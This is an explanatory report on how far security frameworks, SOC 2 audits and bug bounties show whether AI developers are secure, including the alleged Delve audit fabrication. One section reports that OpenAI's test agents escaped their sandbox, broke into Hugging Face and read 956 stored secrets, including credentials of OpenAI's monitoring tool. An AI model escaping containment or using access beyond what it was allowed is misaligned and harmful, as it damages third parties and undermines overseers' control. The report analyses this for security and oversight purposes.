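| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
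| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

Bug bounties appear at SL2, together with the outside reviews. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

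A SOC 2 control may correspond only loosely to these levels. METR's login rule illustrates this, though only as an illustration, because METR is an evaluator. The rule's wording arguably allows password-only login, which falls short of SL1, but METR's stricter practice matches a measure that RAND lists for sensitive systems at SL2. A reader therefore can't convert the report into a security level.

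RAND's summaries of the security levels cite outside standards, but none mentions SOC 2. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information held by contractors, or an equivalent. SL4 calls for FedRAMP High, the strictest of the government's standard requirements for cloud services, and SL5 calls for protection equal to that of top-secret intelligence.

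RAND groups the 38 methods of theft into nine categories, among them stolen credentials, bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers, and warns that strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a capable attacker has a 5% chance (again an invented figure) of success in each category, independent of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. Making one category perfectly secure lowers the total only to about 34%, and making four perfectly secure still leaves it at about 23%. Even if a SOC 2 examination led a developer to excellent control over accounts and credentials, most of this risk would remain.

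Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for state agencies. A security team that plans for ordinary attackers has little reason to defend against those eight, so an auditor who works from that team's list of controls is unlikely to notice that the defenses are missing.

RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The levels are best read as a structured summary of expert opinion, since nobody has tested them experimentally against attacks by states.

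RAND's security levels also cover only the theft of model weights. They exclude tampering with training data, as well as prompt injection unless it leads to running code. A developer could therefore meet SL4 and still sell a chatbot that leaks one customer's data to another.

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) kept the 2024 levels for weights, renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, and added a matching set, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how that make models better. It identified 44 ways this knowledge can leak. A developer can watch for weights leaving its systems because the files are huge, but an idea can leak through a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen.

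The main remedy at the higher levels is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. This is expensive for a research organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. A developer may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas.

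It is hard to establish how far developers have got in meeting RAND's security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a guess about the industry rather than a finding about any company. RAND offers the levels as a self-assessment tool for developers, and describes the 2024 version as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer's claim to meet SL3 is therefore its own opinion unless an outsider has checked it.

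### When the intruder is the company's own model

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

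The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that a developer's internal test systems can put other companies, and the developer's own credentials, at risk, so a buyer has reason to care whether a SOC 2 report covers those systems. OpenAI's public description of its SOC 2 coverage doesn't show whether the test environment was in scope, so the incident isn't evidence that an auditor overlooked something. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of the incident.

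The warnings before the break-in show a further problem that a wider boundary would not fix. On 27 June the monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Sabin, OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

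If a company's listed control is that on-call staff investigate every serious alert promptly, an auditor who sampled an alert like the one on 27 June would find that the tool had worked, someone had responded, and the decision had been recorded. The auditor would have no exception to report, even though the staff had misjudged what the alert meant. A test of whether people followed a procedure is not designed to catch that kind of mistake.

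An agent inside a developer's network also resembles a dishonest employee more than an outside hacker, because it starts with some legitimate access. In RAND's scheme, defences against insiders begin at SL3. A company with basic security and a clean SOC 2 report may still not have planned for this kind of intruder.

### The case for a floor

The AICPA designed SOC 2 to let a company trust a supplier with its information, so a defender could fairly object that most of these complaints concern things it was never meant to do. The hospital that wants to send patient letters through a chatbot mainly needs to know whether patients' details will leak. Checking the production system against promises about customer data is roughly the right examination for that purpose.

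The basics also help against stronger attackers, since a developer that can't close a former employee's account on time is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security foundations are important, because a security team needs them before it can monitor its systems, respond to incidents or add more advanced protections. Many measures at SL1 and SL2 are ordinary items in a SOC 2 report, such as restricted access, encryption, staff training, supplier reviews and an incident plan.

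SOC 2 may also make a company do these things sooner. A young company with a popular product and four engineers has many reasons to postpone access reviews, but a large customer that insists on a report gives it a reason to do them promptly.

The objection holds for customer data but is weaker for everything else. RAND says the most important concern at SL2 is to leave no blind spots, but SOC 2 lets management decide what the auditor examines. The report therefore sets a minimum level of security only for the systems in its system description, and that minimum depends on what the company has promised. A developer with very secure production servers may have an equally secure research cluster outside that description, and it probably uses many of the same tools on both. But a reader who infers this is guessing about the company's habits, because the auditor has given no opinion on the cluster.

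SOC 2 reports also have audiences other than customers. Citing one is a relevant answer to a buyer who asks about stored prompts, but close to irrelevant when a legislator asks whether a foreign government could steal the developer's models, even if the report is entirely accurate.

### What companies add

Anthropic lists two ISO certificates beside its SOC 2 reports. One of them, ISO 27001, certifies that a company has a working system for managing information security, including assigned responsibilities, regular risk assessments and a process for correcting problems. Because the certificate is awarded against a set standard, it partly answers the complaint that a SOC 2 company is measured against its own promises. The company still chooses which parts of the organisation the certificate covers, so a buyer who cares about research systems has to read the scope stated on it. EY's *How to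 build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* presents ISO certification as a complement to a SOC report. That is about right, since the two overlap heavily and both let the company choose what is covered.

ISO 42001 is the AI counterpart to ISO 27001, the information security standard. It requires a company to have a system for managing the risks of the AI it builds or uses, including effects on people outside the company. Anthropic announced its certificate as support for its commitments to responsible development, and shares it through its Trust Center. The standard partly fills the gap left by the SOC 2 criteria, which don't mention AI. But it covers how a company manages AI, so a certifier can approve a sound process for testing models without trying to break one. A buyer worried about prompt injection would learn more from the test results.

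Penetration tests supply evidence of that sort and can find weaknesses that no list of controls covers. How much a test shows depends on who does it and what they may access. Some tests are a week spent on a public website. At SL3, RAND expects an elite, well-funded outside team with access to designs and code. That team also tests what a dishonest employee could do and pays particular attention to the model weights. At SL4, RAND wants testers with experience of intelligence agencies. A company that says only that it commissions regular penetration tests could mean any of these.

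Embedded assessors, the newest addition, are outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in the autumn of 2026, and METR takes part in both. The assessors can examine research systems and unreleased models not covered in any product description, and they can follow up on unexpected findings instead of working through a list that management wrote. For example, they could have asked why a test continued after an alert.

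Outside investigators' access still depends on an agreement with the company, which can redact some of what they publish. What they are well placed to judge also depends on their organisation's expertise. METR specialises in what models can do and how they behave, so it is well suited to investigating agents that escape a test, but less obviously suited to judging whether a data centre could withstand an attack by a hostile state.

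## How far can readers rely on SOC 2 auditors?

A clean SOC 2 report is of little use unless an accountant did the audit work behind it. Most accountants probably do that work. But in March 2026, anonymous customers of Delve, a compliance software start-up, alleged that it had written auditors' conclusions in advance for hundreds of companies, including several AI start-ups. The accounting profession's rules forbid this, but enforcement depends heavily on accountants checking one another's files.

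### Who pays and who reads

Suppose a large landlord won't sign with Pellworth, the hypothetical start-up with the tenant chatbot, until it has a SOC 2 report. Pellworth chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and it wants a clean opinion quickly and cheaply. The landlord would benefit from a stricter auditor but has no say in the choice. If the landlord's purchasing department only checks that a report exists, Pellworth gains no sales by paying for a stricter audit.

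Companies also pay for their own financial audits, so this conflict of interest is not new. It is hard to say how many buyers read the SOC 2 reports they ask for. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the post that made the allegations public, describes only one company's experience, and its author has a grievance. When the author's company tried to use its SOC 2 report to win customers, quite a few large ones never looked at it, while others refused to take it at face value and asked for the evidence behind it.

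Vendors of compliance software are another party with an interest in the outcome. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), there are now dozens of them, and they dominate online searches for SOC 2 services. The software can be an improvement because it collects records automatically from a company's systems, replacing the dozens of screenshots that staff once sent the auditor. But most vendors are not accounting firms and can't give an opinion, so some refer their customers to a network of firms that can. These firms are often small, and some have operations overseas.

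An auditor in such a network may lose Pellworth's fee if it is strict with Pellworth. It may also lose every client the vendor would have sent if the vendor comes to see it as slow or difficult.

Price competition makes this worse. Delve first offered DeepDelver's company a price of $15,000. The company ended up paying $6,000, which included an ISO 27001 examination and a 200-hour penetration test. DeepDelver later asked the director of a certification firm for a price and was offered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for less than $2,000. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, $2,000 buys 20 hours. If half of that goes to SOC 2, the auditor has about 18 minutes for each of the 33 security criteria, including the time needed to write the report. Cheaper labour would buy more hours, and a small company with one simple product does need less work, but it is still hard to see how that price could cover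 a Type 2 examination.

### What independence requires

The AICPA's code of conduct requires a SOC 2 auditor to be independent of the company it examines. It must also be independent of any software vendor responsible for part of what it examines, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026). In other cases, the auditor must identify any threats to its independence, judge how serious each one is, and find a safeguard. If no safeguard is good enough, the auditor must turn the work down.

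Several common contract terms can create such a threat:

- The auditor gets a large share of its clients from one vendor, or works with that vendor exclusively.
- The vendor sets a deadline without regard to how much work the auditor thinks is necessary.
- The vendor may observe the audit or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor for access to evidence.
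- A ban on "disparaging" the vendor stops the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

The auditor has to set its own fee, and its independence may be impaired if a vendor sells the examination as part of a package and controls the price. Delve's $6,000 offer raises that concern, although DeepDelver's account doesn't show who set the auditor's fee.

The code does not ban referrals or referral fees, but an auditor that pays or receives a fee must disclose it in writing to its client. Pellworth would therefore learn of the arrangement, but the landlord reading Pellworth's report might not. The code also prohibits auditors from guaranteeing a clean result or letting a vendor guarantee one for them. The AICPA's ethics committee has since clarified the independence requirements for this kind of work, effective 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

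### Who checks the auditors

State boards of accountancy license the accountants who sign SOC 2 opinions. Pawlicki, the AICPA vice president, told the Journal of Accountancy that unlicensed people who sign fraudulent reports as accountants are breaking state law, and so are licensed ones who have not enrolled in peer review.

In a peer review, outside accountants examine a selection of an audit firm's work, normally every three years. The reviewer reads working papers and reports and interviews staff, according to the AICPA, and must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. This makes peer review the main routine check on whether an auditor did the testing its report describes. A state board can revoke a licence, but it usually acts only after someone reports a problem.

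In New York, a state committee oversees peer review, but the Pennsylvania Institute of CPAs runs the reviews for most New York firms. NYSED's *2025 Peer Review Oversight Committee Report* (2026) records that the institute continued to give the committee only limited information, in keeping with the AICPA's peer review standards, and that the committee's staff looked for other sources so that it could keep monitoring firms. But rule changes have allowed the committee to make significantly more referrals.

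Peer review does not cover software vendors, because they do not sign opinions. Customers misled by a vendor have to rely on ordinary fraud and contract law.

### What the leaked Delve files contain

Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023. The company promised that its AI would get customers through SOC 2 in days. By July 2025, it had raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners.

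In December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public, and that Delve was writing the reports itself. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the spreadsheet had become public through human error, that the accusations were false, and that their audit reports were still valid. DeepDelver published its analysis of the files on 19 March 2026.

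The number most often repeated from that analysis, 493 out of 494, is the share of SOC 2 files in which DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on staff devices. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes the allegation more broadly, as 493 nearly identical reports. DeepDelver also found a sentence with a grammatical mistake in 492 of the files. Both sentences come from the system description, which is management's part of the report. The count is good evidence that hundreds of companies described their security in the same words, but it doesn't show what their auditors did.

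The part that auditors are supposed to write looks worse. DeepDelver reports that all 259 Type 2 files contained the same tests and the same results. For instance, every file stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of former customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company had only a 5% chance (an invented figure) of losing a customer in those months, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or less than two in a million. Some files were tests of Delve's system, with random letters in place of a company name, so the true number of companies is lower. But even with fifty files left out, the chance would be only about two in 100,000.

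DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion and test results, although the customer had not yet supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. An auditor can reasonably plan tests in advance, but can't know the results.

These were drafts, however. If auditors later did their own tests and replaced the text, Delve's template would have been a bad idea but not a fraud. DeepDelver compares drafts with final reports in two examples, where the only change was the auditor's digital signature, and asserts that the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. The case against the auditors depends on that assertion, which anyone with a larger set of final reports could check.

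Other allegations concern the evidence customers supplied. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software offered ready-made board minutes, a list of ten default risks, and responses to three imaginary security incidents. The author admits that their own company adopted minutes for a board meeting that never happened. This admission is more persuasive than a second-hand accusation, even though the author is anonymous, because people rarely invent stories that make themselves look dishonest.

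DeepDelver also alleges that Accorp, the audit firm whose licence number already appeared in the drafts, operated from India and had no real presence at its US addresses. Overseas staff can do competent audit work, so the more serious allegation is that the firm signed conclusions it had not reached itself.

### Delve's denial and what followed

Delve denies the allegations. According to the summary in *The Delve Scandal* (bsykes, 2026), Delve replied publicly that it only provides automation, that independent auditors issue the reports, that the templates are standard in the industry, and that pre-filled evidence is just a starting point. In a later post, Delve said it had "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026).

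Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the main charge that Delve wrote conclusions for other people to sign. Templates are a fair explanation for the 493 matching descriptions, but a poor one for 259 matching sets of test results.

Delve's backers distanced themselves from it within weeks. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve had disappeared from the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reported that Delve's chief operating officer had confirmed the split. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve, then restored the main one.

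Many of the customers named in the affair are AI companies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Lovable, the dictation company Wispr Flow and the sales-software company 11x as customers that announced they were moving to rival platforms. DeepDelver's files also include drafts for Cluely, which makes an AI assistant, and Browser Use, whose software lets AI agents operate a web browser. AIChief's *AI gateway LiteLLM cuts ties with controversial Delve* reports that LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to different AI models, decided to start again with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and to find its own auditor. Choosing the auditor separately is sensible whichever software a company uses, because the vendor then has no influence over who gets the work.

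Lovable stated in March that it had already left Delve for Vanta in late 2025, and that an independent firm, Prescient Assurance, had audited it. DeepDelver obtained a Lovable report by asking for it and agrees that Prescient's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, but alleges that the system description and list of controls came from Delve's template, and that the description mentioned safeguards Prescient had not tested. If that is right, a genuine auditor can still sign a report that contains unreliable statements. A safeguard that appears only in the description deserves much less weight than one in the table of tests.

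Companies that relied on flawed reports may also be liable themselves, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Some of Delve's customers handle health data, for which US law sets mandatory rules. Violations can carry up to ten years in prison, according to The Tech.

The accounts of litigation are thin. On 1 April 2026 a plaintiff filed a class action in California against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, alleging that it failed to maintain basic security before a breach. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) links the breach to Mercor's trust in a fraudulent compliance start-up. Captain Compliance itself sells compliance services, and a lawsuit over Mercor's security does not establish wrongdoing by Delve. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class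 action that followed the allegations, which may be the same case.

Chio described the allegations as unproven in late May 2026. In December it was still unclear whether any state board or prosecutor had opened a case against Delve or the auditors.

### Whether the new peer reviews would catch it

The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy had warned about "fast and easy" reports on 1 February, several weeks before DeepDelver's post. In the article, a director at the audit firm Schellman complained that some firms' reports were so alike that any five would differ only in the client's logo.

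The AICPA turned this into advice for peer reviewers in May. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to judge a firm. Reviewers should first find out how the firm uses compliance software, whether its timelines are reasonable, and whether it adapts its work to each client. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 work as a risk factor.

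If the risk looks high, the reviewer may pick several engagements, often about five, led by different partners, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't respond to each client's circumstances. Such work is "nonconforming", meaning it materially fails professional standards. The firm then risks a deficiency in its peer review report, and may have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its completed work.

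A reviewer who compared the files from any two engagements would very probably have exposed the conduct that DeepDelver alleges, because nearly every engagement allegedly had the same test results.

A firm that copies only some of its work is harder to catch. A reviewer needs at least two copied files to see a match, so a reviewer with only one file has nothing to compare. If the firm copies the testing in one engagement out of five, a reviewer who draws five at random has about a 26% chance of getting at least two copied ones (1 − 0.8^5 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4). If the firm copies half of its engagements, the chance rises to about 81%.

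The advice also leaves some gaps. A firm outside the peer review programme will not get a reviewer, and one inside it may sign reports for a long time before its next review. A dishonest firm could also use a language model to reword each report so that no two looked alike. A reviewer would then have to ask for the records that the auditor claims to have inspected. Honest firms often use similar tests for similar controls, so a reviewer can't treat every repeated sentence as misconduct.

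The AICPA planned to start identifying upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work from 1 June and to contact the reviewers early. It also uses "enhanced oversight", in which a specialist re-examines an engagement that a peer reviewer has already judged. This should help, because a reviewer who knows financial audits may know little about cloud security. The AICPA is also considering a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge. A badge would save buyers some work, but they would need to know what a firm had to do to get one.

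### Do companies with SOC 2 reports have fewer breaches?

Even honest audits might not reduce break-ins. In these articles and interviews, the AICPA bases its case for SOC 2 on licensing, ethics and professional standards, and gives no figures on breaches. The evidence from the Delve affair concerns whether auditors did their work, so it doesn't show whether that work prevents harm either.

A simple comparison of breach rates at companies with and without SOC 2 reports could easily mislead, because it can make the examination look harmful even if it lowers the risk for every company that undergoes it. Suppose an examination cuts a company's yearly risk of a breach by a quarter, from 8% to 6% for large companies and from 2% to 1.5% for small ones (all figures here are invented). Large companies are more likely to get a report because their customers demand one. Suppose they make up 80% of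 the companies with reports and 20% of those without. The yearly breach rate would then be 5.1% among companies with reports and 3.2% among the rest.

The bias could also run the other way, because companies that already take security seriously may find it easier to get a report. Following the same companies before and after their first examination would remove some of these differences. But a start-up often gets its first report just as it wins larger customers and becomes a more attractive target.

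Researchers would also struggle to get good data, because most reports are confidential and companies don't disclose every breach. Companies with better monitoring may discover more of their breaches. If some reports are fabricated, a study that counts them as real will make genuine audits look less effective than they are.

### Checking a report before relying on it

A reader can check the basics in less than an hour, given the full report and the state board's public register of licences.

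| What to check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Company | The legal name matches the company in the contract, and the report covers the product on sale |
| Dates | It is a Type 2 report, the period is long enough for important controls to have run, and it ended recently |
| Scope | The auditor's opinion and the table of tests cover every category that the company advertises |
| Opinion and exceptions | The opinion is unqualified, and management explains each failed test |
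| Licence | The firm that signed holds a current licence, and any licence number in the report belongs to that firm |
| Peer review | The firm's latest review is recent, has a passing grade, and included SOC 2 work |

Some of these checks would have raised questions about the leaked Delve files. DeepDelver found one customer's draft report in which the description claimed all five categories but the tests covered only security. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number inside.

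A well-made fake would pass most of the checks in the table, so it also helps to read the auditor's tests. The Journal of Accountancy's February article suggests asking whether the controls reflect the risks of the company's industry and whether the tests suit the controls. In a rushed report, the auditor may have done little more than ask staff whether a control works. If an AI company's report lists tests that would suit an online store equally well, readers have reason to ask more questions.

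Large buyers can do much of what the AICPA now recommends to peer reviewers. A bank with two hundred software suppliers probably has several reports from the same audit firm and can compare their test results.

Buyers can also ask for one or two of the documents the report relies on, such as the latest risk assessment or the penetration tester's findings. DeepDelver's company told customers it had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, when it had only run an automated scan. It lost several deals because it got stuck in security reviews by customers who asked for proof.

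## How does a bug bounty work, from the rules to the payment?

DeepDelver alleges that auditors in the Delve case signed conclusions that somebody else wrote. A bounty hunter can't easily do anything similar, because companies normally pay only for flaws that their own staff can reproduce. But the company still decides which systems outsiders may test, whether a report counts, how serious the flaw is, and when the researcher may write about it.

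### Before the testing starts

Suppose a freelance researcher wants to test the security of Pellworth, the start-up whose chatbot answers tenants' questions. She first reads the scope, which lists the systems she may test and the kinds of flaw Pellworth pays for. If she goes outside it, she may earn nothing and may lose the company's promise not to sue her.

Bounty rules can exclude many kinds of attack. The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's rules covers the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, attempts to trick employees, denial of service (overloading a system until it fails), and "dependency hijacking" (taking over an outside component that a product relies on). Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since no company wants strangers phishing its staff or knocking its service offline. But they also cover several of the ways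 to steal model weights that RAND lists, so even an excellent bounty record is almost no evidence that a company can stop those attacks.

Some behavior that looks like a security flaw is intended. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, so OpenAI's July 2024 rules excluded reports that showed only that code had run there. Researchers had to show that they had got out of the sandbox, and the rules listed the system details they should send as proof. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code, its programming tool. A user can let the tool edit files without asking each time, and if other software on the machine then runs those files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility.

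The rules of engagement govern how the researcher tests. OpenAI's rules restrict researchers to their own accounts. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete any copies. At Pellworth, the researcher would use her own two test accounts and check whether one can open the other's lease. If it can, she has proved the flaw exists without exposing a real tenant. She still doesn't know how many leases an attacker could reach, and the rules forbid her to find out. Pellworth has to work that out from its own records, and her reward may depend on the answer.

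### From the report to the payment

The researcher then writes the report. Anthropic asks for steps that its staff can repeat and a working proof of concept, which demonstrates that the attack succeeds. It wants one flaw per report, unless the researcher has to combine several to show the harm. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but sets no time limit for the investigation or the fix.

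The next step is triage, in which someone checks whether the reported flaw is real, new and in scope. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report it received, and only if its staff can fully reproduce the problem, so sending a vague note to claim first place doesn't work. Anthropic also pays a single bounty for several flaws with one underlying cause. If one mistake exposes Pellworth's leases, invoices and repair records, a researcher who finds all three problems would get one payment. That seems fair, because one repair fixes them all, and paying for each would reward people for splitting up their findings.

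A researcher can also lose a reward because the company's own staff already know about the flaw. In May 2026, Anthropic was already reworking the prompt that Claude Code uses to ask permission to run a command. It still welcomed reports of ways around the prompt, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covered them. Researchers can't check such a decision because they can't see the company's list of known flaws.

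If the report passes triage, the company rates its severity. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI started from a public table of ratings for common kinds of flaw, maintained by Bugcrowd, the company that handles its reports. OpenAI could then change the rating "at OpenAI's sole discretion", based on how likely or harmful an attack would be. It promised researchers a detailed explanation of any downgrade. A report in the lowest category, "informational", earned nothing.

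Some companies pay once they have confirmed the flaw, and others wait until they have fixed it. In either case, the researcher has no bargaining power by the time the company pays. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw, and OpenAI denies its legal protection to anyone who uses threats or extortion. These bans are necessary because bounty programmes would otherwise invite blackmail, but they also mean that researchers have to hand over everything they know before they learn how much they will be paid.

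### When the researcher may publish

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. But when OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it forbade participants to publish the flaws they submitted, according to TechTarget. Researchers have long disliked such bans because they lose the credit and the company can fix its mistakes without telling anyone.

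By July 2024, OpenAI's rules allowed researchers to publish their findings once its security team had agreed, and the team aimed to agree within 90 days of receiving a report. OpenAI has a separate policy for CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. Under that policy, researchers can't publish while a fix is under way. Once the fix is finished, they and OpenAI agree on when to publish. OpenAI also lists its confirmed CVEs on a public page and credits the finder on request.

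Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but its bounty rules make them wait for its written confirmation and set no deadline for giving it. Anthropic does set deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it now waits 30 days before publishing a high-severity or critical flaw and 45 days before publishing any other, down from 90 days. A researcher who gave Anthropic the same 30 days and then published without its consent would break the bounty rules. Anthropic may well reply much sooner, but finders set deadlines because the recipient of a report has reasons to delay an embarrassing repair, and Anthropic has those reasons too.

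These rules make it harder to interpret a lack of published flaws in a developer's systems. Researchers may have found none, or they may still be waiting for permission to publish.

### Platforms, private programmes and unpaid policies

Many companies run their bounties through a platform, which publishes the rules, receives the reports, passes on the money, and often supplies staff to do the initial check of each report. OpenAI chose Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards when it launched its programme, while Anthropic uses HackerOne. Researchers in Anthropic's programme must register their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to every request they send. This helps Anthropic's security team tell participants from attackers, although an attacker could presumably copy a participant's name.

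The company pays the platform, so researchers can't count on it to judge disputes neutrally, though it also needs a good reputation among researchers, who can take their skills elsewhere. The platform often has no power to decide the important questions. Anthropic, for example, reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith.

Anyone can join a public programme, subject to legal limits. Anthropic, for example, excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. In a private programme, the company chooses the participants. Anthropic takes applications for its separate bounty on jailbreaks and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. GitHub, a code-hosting service, split its bounty into a public and a private programme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug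 bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

A private programme gives triage staff fewer bad reports to read, and the company can trust participants with more sensitive systems, but fewer people look for bugs. Twenty invited experts may well find more bugs than a thousand beginners would, but an outsider usually can't tell who was invited or how hard they worked.

Reports made under an unpaid disclosure policy go through much the same stages, except for the payment. Such a policy is useful to someone who finds a flaw by chance and wants to tell the company without risking a lawsuit. A bounty also attracts people who search for flaws. Anthropic used to run an unpaid programme on HackerOne, but closed it to new reports on 7 May 2026 and now directs everyone to the paid one, so people no longer have to work out which programme to use.

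### What the developers pay

OpenAI's programme opened in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000. In July 2024 its listing still showed $200 to $6,500 for a typical flaw, with $20,000 as the maximum. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", a category that few flaws fit.

The November 2026 increase affected more people. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the API Platform, is now up to $30,000. The base reward for exceptional flaws stayed at $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000.

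The bonuses multiply one another. In an example from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, the exceptional flaw, worth $100,000 before bonuses, is in a recent feature (a factor of 1.30), the report is high quality (1.15), and the researcher is in the highest loyalty tier. The total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty factor of 1.15, since 100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925. A researcher with no loyalty bonus would get $149,500 for the same report.

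OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for. It added the difference to bounties it had paid in the 30 days before the announcement. This is fair to people who reported shortly before the increase, and it gives researchers who expect another increase less reason to hold back a flaw until then.

Google launched a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for the same attack through a standard one. An attack that steals sensitive data earns at most $15,000 in either tier. heise online's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* lists search, the Gemini app, Gmail and Drive among the flagship products, and gives the example of an attack in which a doctored calendar entry opens someone's smart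 shutters. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the reward to $30,000.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | ChatGPT, Codex, API Platform | Infrastructure and code | Search, Gemini app, Gmail, Drive |
| Highest base reward | $100,000 | No maximum in the written rules | $20,000 |
| Highest total | About $172,000 | No maximum in the written rules | $30,000 |
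| Who receives reports | Bugcrowd | HackerOne | Google |

The fivefold difference between OpenAI's and Google's rewards in the table doesn't measure how much each company values security. Google spreads its rewards over several programmes, and the $20,000 applies to one kind of attack on AI products. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover its cloud services separately and place flaws in Workspace, its office software, under another programme. OpenAI also has separate programmes, including one for abuse and safety risks and a private one that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology.

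OpenAI and Anthropic also treat new features differently. OpenAI pays extra for flaws in them and plans short campaigns with separate bonuses. Anthropic treats a feature released as a preview or beta as "non-core" for its first month, which presumably means a lower reward. OpenAI's approach is better for customers who start using a feature on its first day, because it attracts attention when the code has had the least testing. Anthropic's approach saves it from paying full price for flaws that its own engineers were probably about to find.

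### Is the search worth the researcher's time?

A researcher's expected return is her chance of being first with a valid report, times the reward, minus the cost of the search. A 5% chance of $30,000 is worth $1,500 before costs. If the search takes 40 hours and she could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, she gives up $2,000 in earnings and loses $500 on average. She would need a chance of about 6.7% to break even.

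The 5% combines two risks. Suppose she has a 10% chance of finding a critical flaw and, if she does, a 50% chance that nobody has already reported it. The table shows what happens to the $1,500 as conditions get worse, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above. All the probabilities and the $10,000 reward for a less serious flaw are invented.

| Change | Expected reward before costs |
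|---|---|
| None | $1,500 |
| More competitors halve her chance of being first | $750 |
| A 40% chance that OpenAI downgrades the flaw and pays $10,000 | $550 |
| Payment arrives six months late, at a 10% yearly discount | About $524 |

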